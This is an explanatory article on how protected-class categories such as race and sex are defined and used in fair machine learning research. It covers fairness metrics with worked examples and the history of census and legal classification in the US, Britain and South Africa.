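# Protected-class categories in fairness research: critiques from nonbinary identity, intersectionality and the history of demographic classification

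## What is a protected class, and how does it become data?

Many banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software that learns from past records to make predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Researchers in fair machine learning study whether these systems treat some groups worse than others. They usually sort the people in a dataset into groups, such as men and women or Black and white people, and check whether some statistic of the system's decisions is about equal for each group. They call this family of tests group fairness.

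Most of the groups in fairness research come from discrimination law. A protected class is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a law forbids discrimination. Researchers treat each characteristic as an axis, such as gender, and each group as one value on that axis, such as women. Critics object that these categories leave out nonbinary people (whose gender is not exclusively man or woman), misdescribe people who belong to several groups at once, and carry over choices made by census offices and race scientists. Other critics say governments should not record such categories at all.

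### The legal lists and why researchers borrowed them

In the United States, the list of protected classes depends on the sector. For employment, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* lists race, color, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status), national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information. Housing law adds familial status, and credit law adds marital status and receipt of public assistance.

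Britain has one list for most purposes. The *Equality Act 2010* names nine "protected characteristics": race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Some of these categories differ from those in American law. A transgender worker is covered under "sex" in Chicago but under a separate characteristic, gender reassignment, in London, and the Act's definition of sex refers only to "a man or to a woman". British law also counts nationality as part of race. A data column headed "sex" or "race" therefore doesn't have a single legal meaning across the two countries.

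Computer scientists adopted these lists partly because they were writing about lending, hiring and other decisions that the law already regulates. There is also a moral argument, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023). In the chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, they imagine an employer who rejects left-handed applicants. That would be arbitrary, but left-handed people don't meet the same refusal from schools, banks and landlords. Race and gender have shaped people's chances in all of these places at once, which is why they deserve special concern.

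*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* calls the American list of protected classes "not arbitrary" and traces it to particular histories of oppression and protest. It also shows how much chance shaped the list, citing the last-minute amendment that added sex to the 1964 employment law. For constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has named criteria for giving a trait extra protection, including a history of discrimination, political powerlessness and immutability.

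Convenience also mattered. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that legal standards of fairness already rely on census-like data, and that a single column per characteristic is easy to measure and act on.

Researchers have studied the listed classes unevenly. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 1,570 papers and found that those focusing on a particular kind of discrimination mostly chose race or gender. Only eight dealt with disability, which is on both legal lists above. Their count leaves out the many papers that only use a "sex" or "race" column in an experiment, so it better reflects what researchers study in depth than which columns they use.

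In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing a "protected ground", which is a category in law, from a "sensitive attribute", which is whatever represents that category in a dataset. The attribute may be a guess or a stand-in. They add that an unequal statistic does not by itself prove discrimination. In EU law it can create a presumption of discrimination, which the accused party must then rebut, and a court decides whether the practice was justified.

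### Two tests, worked through

The notation has three variables. *Y* is the true outcome, for example whether an applicant would do a job well (1) or not (0). *Ŷ* ("Y-hat") is the system's decision, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. *A* is the applicant's group. P(… | …) means the probability that the first statement is true among people for whom the second is true.

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group. For any two groups *a* and *b*:

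P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, this means that suitable applicants have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group (equal true positive rates). When y = 0, it means the same for unsuitable applicants (equal false positive rates).

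Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a system decides as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable applicants accepted | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Unsuitable applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Unsuitable applicants accepted | 10 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| All applicants accepted | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) |

The system satisfies equalized odds, since the rates are 75% and 75% for suitable people and 25% and 25% for unsuitable ones. It fails demographic parity by ten percentage points. (It would pass a looser version, which some scholars connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of discrimination law: the lower rate is 82% of the higher one.)

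The employer could reach parity by accepting ten more women. If it picks them carelessly and all ten are unsuitable, both groups have 55 acceptances, but 42% of the unsuitable women (25 of 60) get offers, compared with 25% of the unsuitable men. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer can meet demographic parity this way, by choosing well in one group and badly in another. They also object that parity would rule out a flawless system, which here would accept 60 men and 40 women.

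Equalized odds also has a weak point, *Y*, because in practice nobody observes whether someone is suitable. The records hold something like a manager's rating. If managers underrated women, the figure of 40 is wrong and the test relies on that error.

### What the variable *A* assumes

Much of the debate in computer science is about which formula to use, but the critics in this field mostly focus on *A*, which appears in both formulas. *Classification*, the textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that sets out these tests, defines *A* as a discrete variable whose values correspond to "mutually disjoint groups of the population", a definition that contains several assumptions.

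One assumption is that a protected attribute has only a few values, usually two. The mathematics doesn't require this. Hardt and colleagues let *A* take values of any kind, but spent most of their paper on the two-valued case because they thought it contained the main difficulties. In November 2026, Grazioso and colleagues still wrote that the literature generally assumes two-valued attributes. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) reports that most work on fair rankings uses a categorical attribute such as binary gender or discrete race. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists as a limitation that it covers only a single two-valued attribute.

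Another assumption is that each person has exactly one value. If five of the 100 people in the women's column above are nonbinary and ticked the nearer of two boxes, every number in the table stays the same. The law is more flexible. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, a racial group can include several distinct racial groups, so a Black Briton of Nigerian descent can belong to one group defined by color and another defined by national origin, and can complain as a member of either. Whoever builds a dataset has to choose the grouping before any complaint is made.

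Researchers can combine several axes into one variable by giving it values such as "Black woman" and "white man". *Classification* notes that this is always possible, but concedes that it doesn't capture the distinctive disadvantages that people in several protected groups may face.

*A* also doesn't show when a person was classified. A dataset has one row per person and one entry per column, so each person's group stays fixed, even though people and their records move between categories. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) cites the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studied imprisonment in Wisconsin and observed that one person's race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

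Last, the analyst has to know *A*, and often nobody does. Andrus and Villeneuve describe companies whose lawyers advise against collecting such data unless the law requires it, because of privacy rules and because a firm that discovers discrimination may become liable for it. A system without access to *A* can still discriminate on it, because other columns usually reveal it. In a large browsing history, many sites that each correlate only slightly with gender can together predict it well. Deleting *A* therefore tends to leave the problem in place and remove the means of checking for it.

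### Who fills in the column

A person or program has to assign each individual a value of *A*. The four common methods can produce different labels for the same individual.

Self-identification means people choose their own label, usually from options someone else wrote. Andrus and Villeneuve think it is probably the most accurate method, but it leaves many blanks because people often decline to answer when they don't know what a company will do with the information.

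With ascription, an observer assigns the label, for instance by looking at a photograph. This leaves fewer labels missing than asking people directly, but more of the labels are wrong, and some characteristics, such as sexual orientation, can't be read from a face at all. Ascription is appropriate when the suspected harm comes from how people look to a recruiter. The relevant fact is then the recruiter's impression, and an applicant's own answer could be accurate but irrelevant.

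In inference, a statistical model predicts a person's label from names, addresses or other data. Analysts call this imputation when they use it to fill in missing labels and estimate disparities for a whole population. Andrus and Villeneuve find that inference is very common in practice because it is cheap and immediately available, although it carries the greatest risk of error when used alone.

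Administrative records are the hardest to interpret, because they may contain any of the other three, unlabeled. In the field's best-known dispute, for example, the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, made errors that fell more heavily on Black defendants. Hundreds of papers have cited the story, which used data from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, that sorted people as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. When Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the county had assigned people to these categories, he did not know. They suspect that the categories derive from Directive 15, the US government's standard for race and ethnicity data, first issued in 1977.

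### Measuring something that has no ruler

Operationalization means turning an abstract concept such as race into something people can record and count. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea into fairness research from the social sciences. It begins with a person's height, which ought to be easy to measure but still requires deciding whether shoes count and whether standing height matters for someone who uses a wheelchair. The source of the numbers also matters. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so the errors depend on gender.

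Concepts like socioeconomic status are harder to measure because researchers can't observe them directly and must infer them from things such as income and education. The gap between a concept and its measure can hurt people. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured monthly income over a rolling one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

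Measurement validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) applies this standard to social categories themselves, so the race column needs the same scrutiny as the risk score next to it. In the hiring example, suppose nobody asked the applicants their sex, and a clerk guessed it from their first names. If the clerk records ten of the 45 accepted women as men, the acceptance rates become 65 of 110 for men (59%) and 35 of 90 for women (39%). The gap doubles to 20 points, even though the system's decisions haven't changed. If the clerk instead misclassifies accepted and rejected women at the same rate, the gap shrinks.

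Hanna and colleagues also worry about reification, which means treating a human-made category as if it were a fact of nature. They argue that fairness researchers mostly take racial categories as given and treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like blood type, when it is better understood as a relation between people that institutions produce and maintain. A chart of error rates "by race" looks the same whether or not the researcher believes race is a fixed attribute, and it draws attention to the people in the groups rather than to whatever treats them differently.

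When social scientists call race or gender socially constructed, they mean that historical events and political power shaped the category and that it could have turned out otherwise. They do not mean that it is unreal. A school's cut-off date for admission is a convention, but it can put two children born a day apart in different years, with different teachers and friends. Race has far more serious consequences, and Hanna and colleagues accept that researchers must measure it in some form to find out whom a system harms.

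### Five different objections

Complaints about protected-class categories often arrive together, although a remedy for one can do nothing for another.

Some people fit none of the groups in the data. A table with only two gender columns either omits a nonbinary applicant or puts them in the wrong column. Adding a third value to the protected attribute *A* would at least allow that person to be counted.

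Problems with combined groups can arise even when nobody is missing. An employer might accept equal shares of men and women, and equal shares of Black and white applicants, and still turn away nearly all Black women. Scholars of intersectionality, the idea that systems such as racism and sexism interact, doubt that finer groups alone would capture this interaction. The law has also struggled with combined groups. The *Equality Act 2010* contains a section on discrimination because of two characteristics combined, but that section was still not in force in April 2026.

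The objection about measurement applies even to groups whose existence no one disputes. If the label records a clerk's guess and the harm depends on something else, adding more categories won't help. A better label might help, but only for the particular harm under study.

The historical objection is about who created the categories and why, and part of that history involves slavery, colonial rule and eugenics. This origin is a reason to be suspicious of a category, but the category may still be useful today because people who discriminate may be using it too.

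The view that no groups should be recorded resembles the anti-classification principle in legal theory, which holds that decision-makers should take no account of protected characteristics. Keswani and Celis (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, grant that this principle is simple, politically popular and historically effective against open exclusion, but argue that it leaves inherited disadvantage in place. They favor the rival anti-subordination principle, which aims to dismantle social hierarchies and allows decision-makers to use race or gender for that purpose. Decision-makers can do this only if someone records those characteristics.

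## Where did the official categories of race, ethnicity and sex come from?

Governments created most of the categories that fairness researchers use. They used them to divide seats in a legislature, decide who could become a citizen, settle inheritances or, much later, check whether employers were discriminating. Governments have often reused the labels for new purposes with little change.

### Naturalists, citizens and the first census

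The idea of sorting humanity into a few groups by continent and color comes from eighteenth-century natural history. In 1735 the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus divided humans into European, American, Asian and African varieties and gave each a skin color. In the 1758 edition of his *Systema Naturae* he added temperaments and forms of rule, claiming that Asians were governed by opinion and Africans by caprice. The German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach settled on five varieties, and in 1795 he named one of them Caucasian, after the region that had supplied the skull he thought most beautiful in his collection. Blumenbach also insisted that all humans belong to one species and that the varieties shade into one another too gradually for anyone to draw firm lines between them, a caveat that later users of his list mostly forgot.

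The first US census, in 1790, counted free white males, free white females, "all other free persons" and slaves. In *Counting Race*, Mandapat (2025) connects these categories with the politics and social hierarchies of the young country. The government had to count free people and slaves separately because the Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves. The Constitution did not require a separate count of white people, but counting free white males, split at age 16, helped officials judge how many men were available for the army and for work.

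Also in 1790, Congress limited naturalization, the process by which an immigrant becomes a citizen, to free white persons. It extended eligibility to people of African birth or descent in 1870, but did not remove race from the law entirely until 1952. In the meantime, judges had to decide who was white. In 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese immigrant, ruling that "white" meant Caucasian, Blumenbach's term. Three months later it abandoned that definition and denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab whom many anthropologists of the time classed as Caucasian, ruling that "white" meant whatever ordinary people took it to mean.

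### Fractions of ancestry

Through 1840 the census had only two racial categories, white and black. According to the Census Bureau, enumerators generally counted as white any free person who clearly fitted neither. The 1850 census added "mulatto", for people of mixed Black and white ancestry, as a result of a scientific dispute over whether the races were separate species. Polygenists held that they were, with separate origins, and expected people of mixed ancestry, like hybrids of two animal species, to have fewer children and die younger. *History Counts*, a comparison of the American and Brazilian censuses, describes how Josiah Nott, a doctor, slaveholder and polygenist, lobbied senators for census questions to prove the theory. The senators argued over whether to record how far each person was removed from the "pure" races, but approved only the word "mulatto".

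The 1870 census still served this purpose. The government told enumerators to take particular care with the mulatto class, which covered anyone with a "perceptible trace of African blood", because "important scientific results" depended on it (instructions reproduced by the data archive IPUMS USA, 2011). They also had to fill in the column for white people, which enumerators had left blank in 1850.

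The 1890 census used fractions of "black blood" to define four of its racial categories. Access Genealogy's *Native American Census Rules* reprints the definitions, in which "black" meant three-fourths or more, "mulatto" three-eighths to five-eighths, "quadroon" one-fourth, and "octoroon" one-eighth or any trace. Taken literally, these definitions leave gaps. Someone with eleven Black great-great-grandparents out of sixteen (69%) falls between mulatto and black, and someone with five (31%) falls between quadroon and mulatto. Enumerators going door to door could not have worked out such fractions anyway. The Census Office itself judged the resulting figures to be of little value, and quadroon and octoroon were gone from the form by 1900.

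*From “Mulatto” to the “One Drop Rule” (1870–1900)* argues that the classification system was meant to stop anyone of mixed origin from claiming to be white. If so, enumerators didn't need to tell a quadroon from an octoroon, as long as they counted neither as white. By 1930 the government had dropped the intermediate terms and told enumerators to record anyone with both white and Black ancestry as Negro, however small the Black share.

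The same census was the only one to list "Mexican" as a race. In 1935 a federal judge found three Mexican immigrants ineligible for citizenship because they were not white. Mexico protested, and President Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted good relations with the country, had federal agencies classify people of Mexican descent as white. The 1940 census form dropped the Mexican category. Diplomacy helped bring about this change, while Hochschild and Powell's *Racial Reorganization and the United States Census 1850–1930* connects the shifting boundaries of earlier decades with upheaval in the population and finds that those shifts affected every recognized group.

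In Britain, Francis Galton tried to rank races with better mathematics than Nott's. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he sorted men into grades of ability along a bell curve and placed Africans, on average, about two grades below the English, relying partly on travelers' impressions. He later coined the word "eugenics" for a program to improve the human stock by selective breeding. While studying heredity, he also developed the statistical methods of regression and correlation, which social scientists and people who audit algorithms now routinely use.

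### From the enumerator's eye to the respondent's pen

Before 1960, census enumerators usually decided what race to record for each person. In 1960 the Census Bureau began to mail out forms that householders could fill in themselves, and by 1970 most householders also mailed them back. The Bureau adopted self-identification, which many people now defend as a matter of dignity, mainly to save money and improve accuracy. Its studies of the 1950 census had shown that enumerators introduced errors of their own.

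Because of this change, historical tables list two different measures under the same heading. The 1950 figure for a town's Black population is based on how census takers saw the residents, while the 1970 figure is based on how the residents, or whoever filled in the household's form, reported their race.

### Directive 15: categories for enforcing civil rights

By then the government wanted racial data for a different reason, to enforce civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later laws required federal agencies to find out whether employers, schools and lenders were discriminating, but the agencies had no common way of counting people by race or ethnicity. In *Standards for the Classification of Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* (1994), the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that sets rules for federal statistics, traces the solution to a 1973 report on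 the higher education of Chicanos (Mexican Americans), Puerto Ricans and American Indians, which criticized the lack of useful data. A committee of 25 people from federal agencies then drafted common definitions. Four federal bodies agreed to try them for at least a year, and in May 1977 the office issued them for the whole government as Directive 15.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) defines four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and one ethnicity, Hispanic. The definitions use different criteria. A white person is defined geographically, as someone with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. The definition of a Black person is circular, since it requires origins in "any of the black racial groups of Africa". An American Indian needs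 ancestry and also tribal affiliation or recognition by a community. A Hispanic person has a Spanish "culture or origin, regardless of race". Critics pointed out that some people, such as the indigenous peoples of South America, had no proper category.

The 1977 directive warns that its classifications should not be interpreted as "scientific or anthropological in nature" or used to decide who qualifies for a federal program. The Office of Management and Budget's *Recommendations From the Interagency Committee* (1997) explains that the drafters had worked mainly from geography and had civil-rights enforcement particularly in mind. Officials in 1870, by contrast, had wanted careful racial counts for the sake of science.

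Under the directive, agencies were to assign people of mixed origin the one category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". This is a form of ascription, which suits the enforcement of laws against discrimination. The directive also allowed two formats that gave different totals. Suppose a town has 100 Black residents, ten of whom are Hispanic. An agency that asked about race and ethnicity separately would report 100 Black residents, while one that used the combined list, with its category "Black, not of Hispanic origin", would report 90.

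Civil-rights enforcers became some of the directive's strongest defenders. In 1988 the office proposed adding an "Other" race and requiring people to classify themselves. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and large corporations, among others, opposed the plan. Opponents said it would be expensive and would break the continuity of the data, and some members of minority communities suspected it was an attempt to reduce their official numbers. The office left the directive unchanged.

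#### More boxes, and more than one answer

Immigration and intermarriage made the single-choice rule harder to defend. In 1997, the Office of Management and Budget let people mark more than one race but refused to add a "multiracial" box (*Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data*). A person who marks both Black and white can still be counted as Black, whereas a multiracial box would have hidden which races the person meant. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organization, was receptive but held back full support until it knew how the government would tabulate the answers.

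In 2000, the Office of Management and Budget told civil-rights agencies to count anyone who marked white and one minority race toward the minority race. This helped agencies notice discrimination against people whom others might see as Black. Census enumerators in 1930 had followed much the same rule for people with Black and white ancestry, but at that time it helped to keep people out of the white race. The office withdrew its guidance in 2024.

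The 1997 review also shows how categories depend on organized pressure. About 7,000 people sent in preprinted postcards asking the government to class Native Hawaiians with American Indians. Tribal governments objected because they relied on their own category's figures to run federal programs, so the office created a separate category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Native Hawaiians had been about 3% of the old Asian and Pacific Islander group, so officials could learn almost nothing about them from its averages. Arab and Middle Eastern Americans similarly asked for a category to monitor discrimination, but they did not get one because they couldn't agree on who belonged in it.

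The Office of Management and Budget (2024) added a Middle Eastern or North African category and merged race and ethnicity into a single question. It merged them mainly because the separate questions no longer suited many respondents. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino (over 23 million people) either reported no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". The Census Bureau had tested a combined question in 2015 on a sample of 1.2 million housing units, with about 75,000 follow-up interviews, and found that it reduced confusion and left far fewer people in "Some Other Race".

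| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format when people answer for themselves | One or two questions | Two questions | One question |
| Asians and Pacific Islanders | Together | Separate | Separate |
| Hispanic people | An ethnicity, or one item in a combined list | An ethnicity | One item in a combined list |
| People of Middle Eastern or North African origin | White | White | Own category |
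| People of mixed ancestry | One category, as the community sees them | May mark several races | May mark several categories |

The strongest objection to the combined question was that Afro-Latinos might tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and drop out of the Black count. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos, which is good evidence because the test was so large. In detailed interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only the Hispanic box, although they had chosen both Hispanic and Black when researchers recruited them. The office adopted the question and listed the problem for further research.

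Officials had planned to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group" to the instructions, but they removed it after a test in which considerably fewer people reported more than one group when the instructions included it. Some commenters wanted Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese in the Middle Eastern category, but most respondents of those backgrounds had not selected it when it was offered in 2015.

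#### The retreat since 2025

The 2024 notice gave agencies until March 2029 to comply. The Office of Management and Budget first extended this deadline to September 2029, and the deadline for agencies' action plans from September 2025 to March 2026. It later postponed the plans again, to March 2027, without changing the final deadline. Meanwhile, the government's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said the Trump administration was reviewing the 2024 categories and how officials had approved them, according to NHPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories*.

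The standard therefore remains officially in force, but the Census Bureau has moved away from using it. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bureau chose the 1997 categories for the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey that many people treat as a preview of the next census. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that in September the administration proposed to stop asking about race in the census.

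Datasets can preserve even older categories. Adult, a collection of 1994 census records on which fairness researchers have tested many methods, still has "Asian-Pac-Islander" as a race value, although the government split that grouping in 1997.

### Britain and South Africa

Britain's census first asked about ethnicity in 1991. A 1979 trial in the London borough of Haringey had gone badly, partly because residents worried about how the government would use their answers while it was tightening nationality law, and the 1981 census asked only about country of birth. The 1991 question was meant largely for monitoring discrimination. Its options were White, Black Caribbean, Black African, Black Other, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese, with a space for any other group. The list reflects migration from Britain's former colonies, so it separates Indians from Pakistanis, whom Directive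 15 grouped together, and has no equivalent of Hispanic.

South Africa classified people by race to control where they could live and whom they could marry. The Population Registration Act of 1950 listed each resident in a national register, at first as White, Coloured (a term mainly for people of mixed ancestry) or Native, and other laws set restrictions based on that entry. The Act defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or whom others generally accepted as white. In 1966 officials reclassified Sandra Laing, the ten-year-old daughter of two white parents, as Coloured because of her appearance. They reclassified her as White the next year, after parliament made descent the test.

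South Africa's test of being "generally accepted as white" resembles "recognition in his community", the test in the American Directive 15 of 1977. The main difference is that South Africa tied a named individual's rights to their recorded classification, while Directive 15 was meant for statistics and said that the categories should not determine eligibility for programs. South Africa's democratic government later kept much the same groups for another purpose. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires employers to report how many African, Coloured, Indian and white people they employ, and to work to correct underrepresentation.

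### How sex came to have two values

The two values for sex on official forms come largely from birth registration. France took over registration from parish priests in 1792, and its civil code of 1804 required every birth record to state the child's sex. England and Wales began civil registration in 1837 and included a column for sex. States needed this information because their rules on inheritance, marriage and military service differed for men and women. A registrar filled in the column soon after the birth, on the word of a parent or someone else who had been present, and people assumed the entry would stay true for life.

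Some lawmakers handled this differently. Prussia's General Law of 1794 let the parents of an intersex child, one whose body is not clearly male or female, choose whether to raise the child as a boy or a girl, and let the child choose again at eighteen. The only options were still male and female, but a wrong first choice could be corrected. The German civil code of 1900 had no such rule.

In February 1964, two days before the House of Representatives passed the Civil Rights Act, Howard Smith proposed adding "sex" to the bill's employment provisions. Smith was a segregationist from Virginia who opposed the bill. Historians disagree about whether he wanted to defeat it or to help the women's-rights activists who had lobbied him, and he may have wanted both. Representative Martha Griffiths supported the amendment because she feared that the law would otherwise protect Black women but not white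 women. The lawyer Pauli Murray argued that without it the law would mainly benefit Black men. The amendment did not define sex, and in 2020 the Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a worker for being transgender was sex discrimination. It held that it was.

Several governments have since added a third option. In 2007, Nepal's Supreme Court ordered the state to recognize a third gender. Germany introduced the entry "divers" in 2018, at first only for intersex people, after its constitutional court ruled that the existing entries violated their rights. Canada instead asked separate questions about sex at birth and gender in its 2021 census.

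The United States moved in the opposite direction on January 20, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14168. The order recognizes two sexes, defined by whether a person belongs at conception to the sex that produces the large or the small reproductive cell. It requires federal agencies to offer only male and female on their forms and to stop asking about gender identity. Agencies then removed gender-identity questions from surveys, including the National Crime Victimization Survey, which researchers had used to estimate how often transgender people become victims of crime. In November 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the government to apply the same policy to passports while a lawsuit continued.

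The order changes the official concept of sex and removes other questions, but it does not supply a new way to measure sex. Nobody who fills in a form observes reproductive cells at conception, so a federal "sex" column collected under the order still contains what someone wrote on a birth certificate or what a respondent ticked.

In April 2025, Britain's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, even for people with a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex. The case concerned a Scottish law that set a target for women to make up half of the non-executive members of public boards. Ministers had counted transgender women with a certificate toward that target. The judges reasoned that defining sex by certificate would make the Act incoherent, since some of its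 rules, such as those on pregnancy, make sense only for biological women. They also said it would split transgender people into those with and without certificates, two groups that an employer usually couldn't tell apart.

The ruling left the separate protection for gender reassignment in place. The judges added that a transgender woman can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they take her to be a woman.

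### Does a bad origin discredit a category?

The ugly parts of this history are, on their own, weak evidence against protected-class categories, though critics often cite them as a reason for distrust. Philosophers call rejecting an idea only because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Regression, for example, came out of Galton's work on heredity, and critics of racial categories still use it. South Africa's labels are a harder case, because the state enforced apartheid with the same labels it now uses to redress it. But a remedy has to reach the people whom the state harmed as Coloured, and the government would have trouble finding them without the label.

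The sociologist Tukufu Zuberi makes a better version of the argument in *Thicker Than Blood* (2001). He traces racial statistics to eugenics and says that eugenic thinking survives in studies that treat race as a cause of someone's poverty or illness, when the cause is what other people and institutions did. This serious criticism is about present practice, so researchers would have to answer it whatever Galton believed about race.

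The record shows that the official categories could have been different. Iranian Americans were white under the 1997 standard and are Middle Eastern under the 2024 one. Mexicans were officially a separate race for ten years. Anyone who treats the protected attribute *A* as fixed has to explain these changes. Official categories can also become identities. In *Making Hispanics* (2014), the sociologist G. Cristina Mora describes how activists, census officials and Spanish-language broadcasters promoted "Hispanic" as a common label for Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans, who had often seen themselves as separate peoples. Millions of Americans now call themselves Hispanic.

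Directive 15 was meant to give agencies broad groups that they could compare and add up, and groups this broad can hide discrimination from someone auditing an algorithm. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of its 90 applicants of European origin and 20% of its 10 applicants of Middle Eastern origin. Under the 1997 categories all 100 are white, and 56 of them get loans. If 56 of 100 Black applicants also get loans, the lender satisfies demographic parity exactly, and the audit misses the low acceptance rate for Middle Eastern applicants. The people who wrote to the government before 1997 asked for data that could expose this kind of discrimination.

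David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *Classified* (2022) that officials settled on the categories with little debate and that the boundaries make no sense. Chinese, Indian and Filipino Americans share one category, and a Spaniard counts as a member of a minority while an Afghan or an Egyptian does not. He objects most to other institutions using categories meant for record-keeping to distribute opportunities and organize medical research, despite the directive's disclaimer.

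Justice Neil Gorsuch drew on Bernstein's work in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In a concurring opinion, he traced the universities' racial categories to the federal committee of the 1970s. He called them incoherent, noting that "Asian" covers about 60% of the world's population. The majority opinion briefly made the same criticism. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the majority had identified no student whom the universities had prevented from describing their race in more detail.

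Bernstein and Gorsuch are right about the category boundaries, and the wording of Directive 15 largely supports them. Whether this matters depends on how the categories are used. An admissions office that gives weight to a category needs its members to have something relevant in common, and "Asian" is a poor guide to that. An auditor needs to know whether other people treat those members alike. If a lender's staff discriminate against Chinese and Indian applicants alike as Asians, the category will capture the discrimination despite its odd boundaries, but if they favor one group over the other, averaging the two will hide the difference. The auditor can tell which is happening only by collecting more detailed data, as the 2024 standard would have required federal agencies to do by default.

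## What do the race labels in fairness research measure?

The journalists who published the COMPAS data did not know where its race labels came from. The categories resemble those of the census, but Hanna and colleagues point out that there is none for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The data also lists Hispanic as a race, whereas the federal standard at the time treated it as an ethnicity. A Black Cuban defendant therefore had to be recorded as either Black or Hispanic.

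Rates for small groups are also unstable. Of the 7,214 rows in the COMPAS file, only 32 are for Asian defendants and 18 for Native Americans, according to *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024). In a group of 18, one different outcome changes a rate by more than five percentage points.

ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Random mistakes in the race column could not have produced this gap, because such mistakes make groups look more alike.

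Errors in recording race could widen the gap if they depend on a defendant's criminal record. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that Americans who had been to prison were more likely afterwards to describe themselves as Black, and interviewers were more likely to see them that way. Kramer, DeFina and Hannon replied in 2016 that ordinary recording errors could explain much of this pattern. If criminal records did influence how officials in Broward County recorded race, people with long records, who also tend to get high scores, would have been listed as Black slightly more often. This is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points, but nobody can check without knowing who recorded the defendants' race.

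Researchers still use the COMPAS data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses it as one of two benchmarks and reports a ratio of 0.645 between the racial groups' rates of favorable outcomes, well below the usual threshold of 0.8.

### Several things called race

Hanna and colleagues argue that "race" in a dataset can refer to several things, which often don't match. They adapt the following list from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

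| Dimension | How researchers measure it | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity: how people describe themselves in their own words | An open-ended question | Voting, political mobilization, social networks, choice of neighborhood |
| Self-classification: the box people tick | A question with fixed options | Population change, births and deaths, rates of illness |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer decides at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
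| Observed race, after interaction | An interviewer decides after hearing the person's accent, language or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race: what people believe others take them for | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype: physical features | Ratings or measurements of skin color, hair and facial features | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, health care |

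Ana Peralta, an invented New Yorker whose parents came from the Dominican Republic, can be classified in several ways, none of them mistaken. When asked her race without being given options, she says "Dominican". On a form with a single list, she ticks only "Hispanic". A security guard who sees her across a shop would write down "Black", while a landlord who has only spoken to her by phone would write "Hispanic". She thinks most strangers take her for Latina, and an interviewer using a ten-point skin color chart gives her a seven.

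Now suppose a shopping center uses software to choose which visitors its guards should search, and the software has learned from the guards' past choices. It assesses 200 people:

- 100 are white by every measure, and it flags 10 of them.
- 60 tick "Black" and look Black to the guards, and it flags 18.
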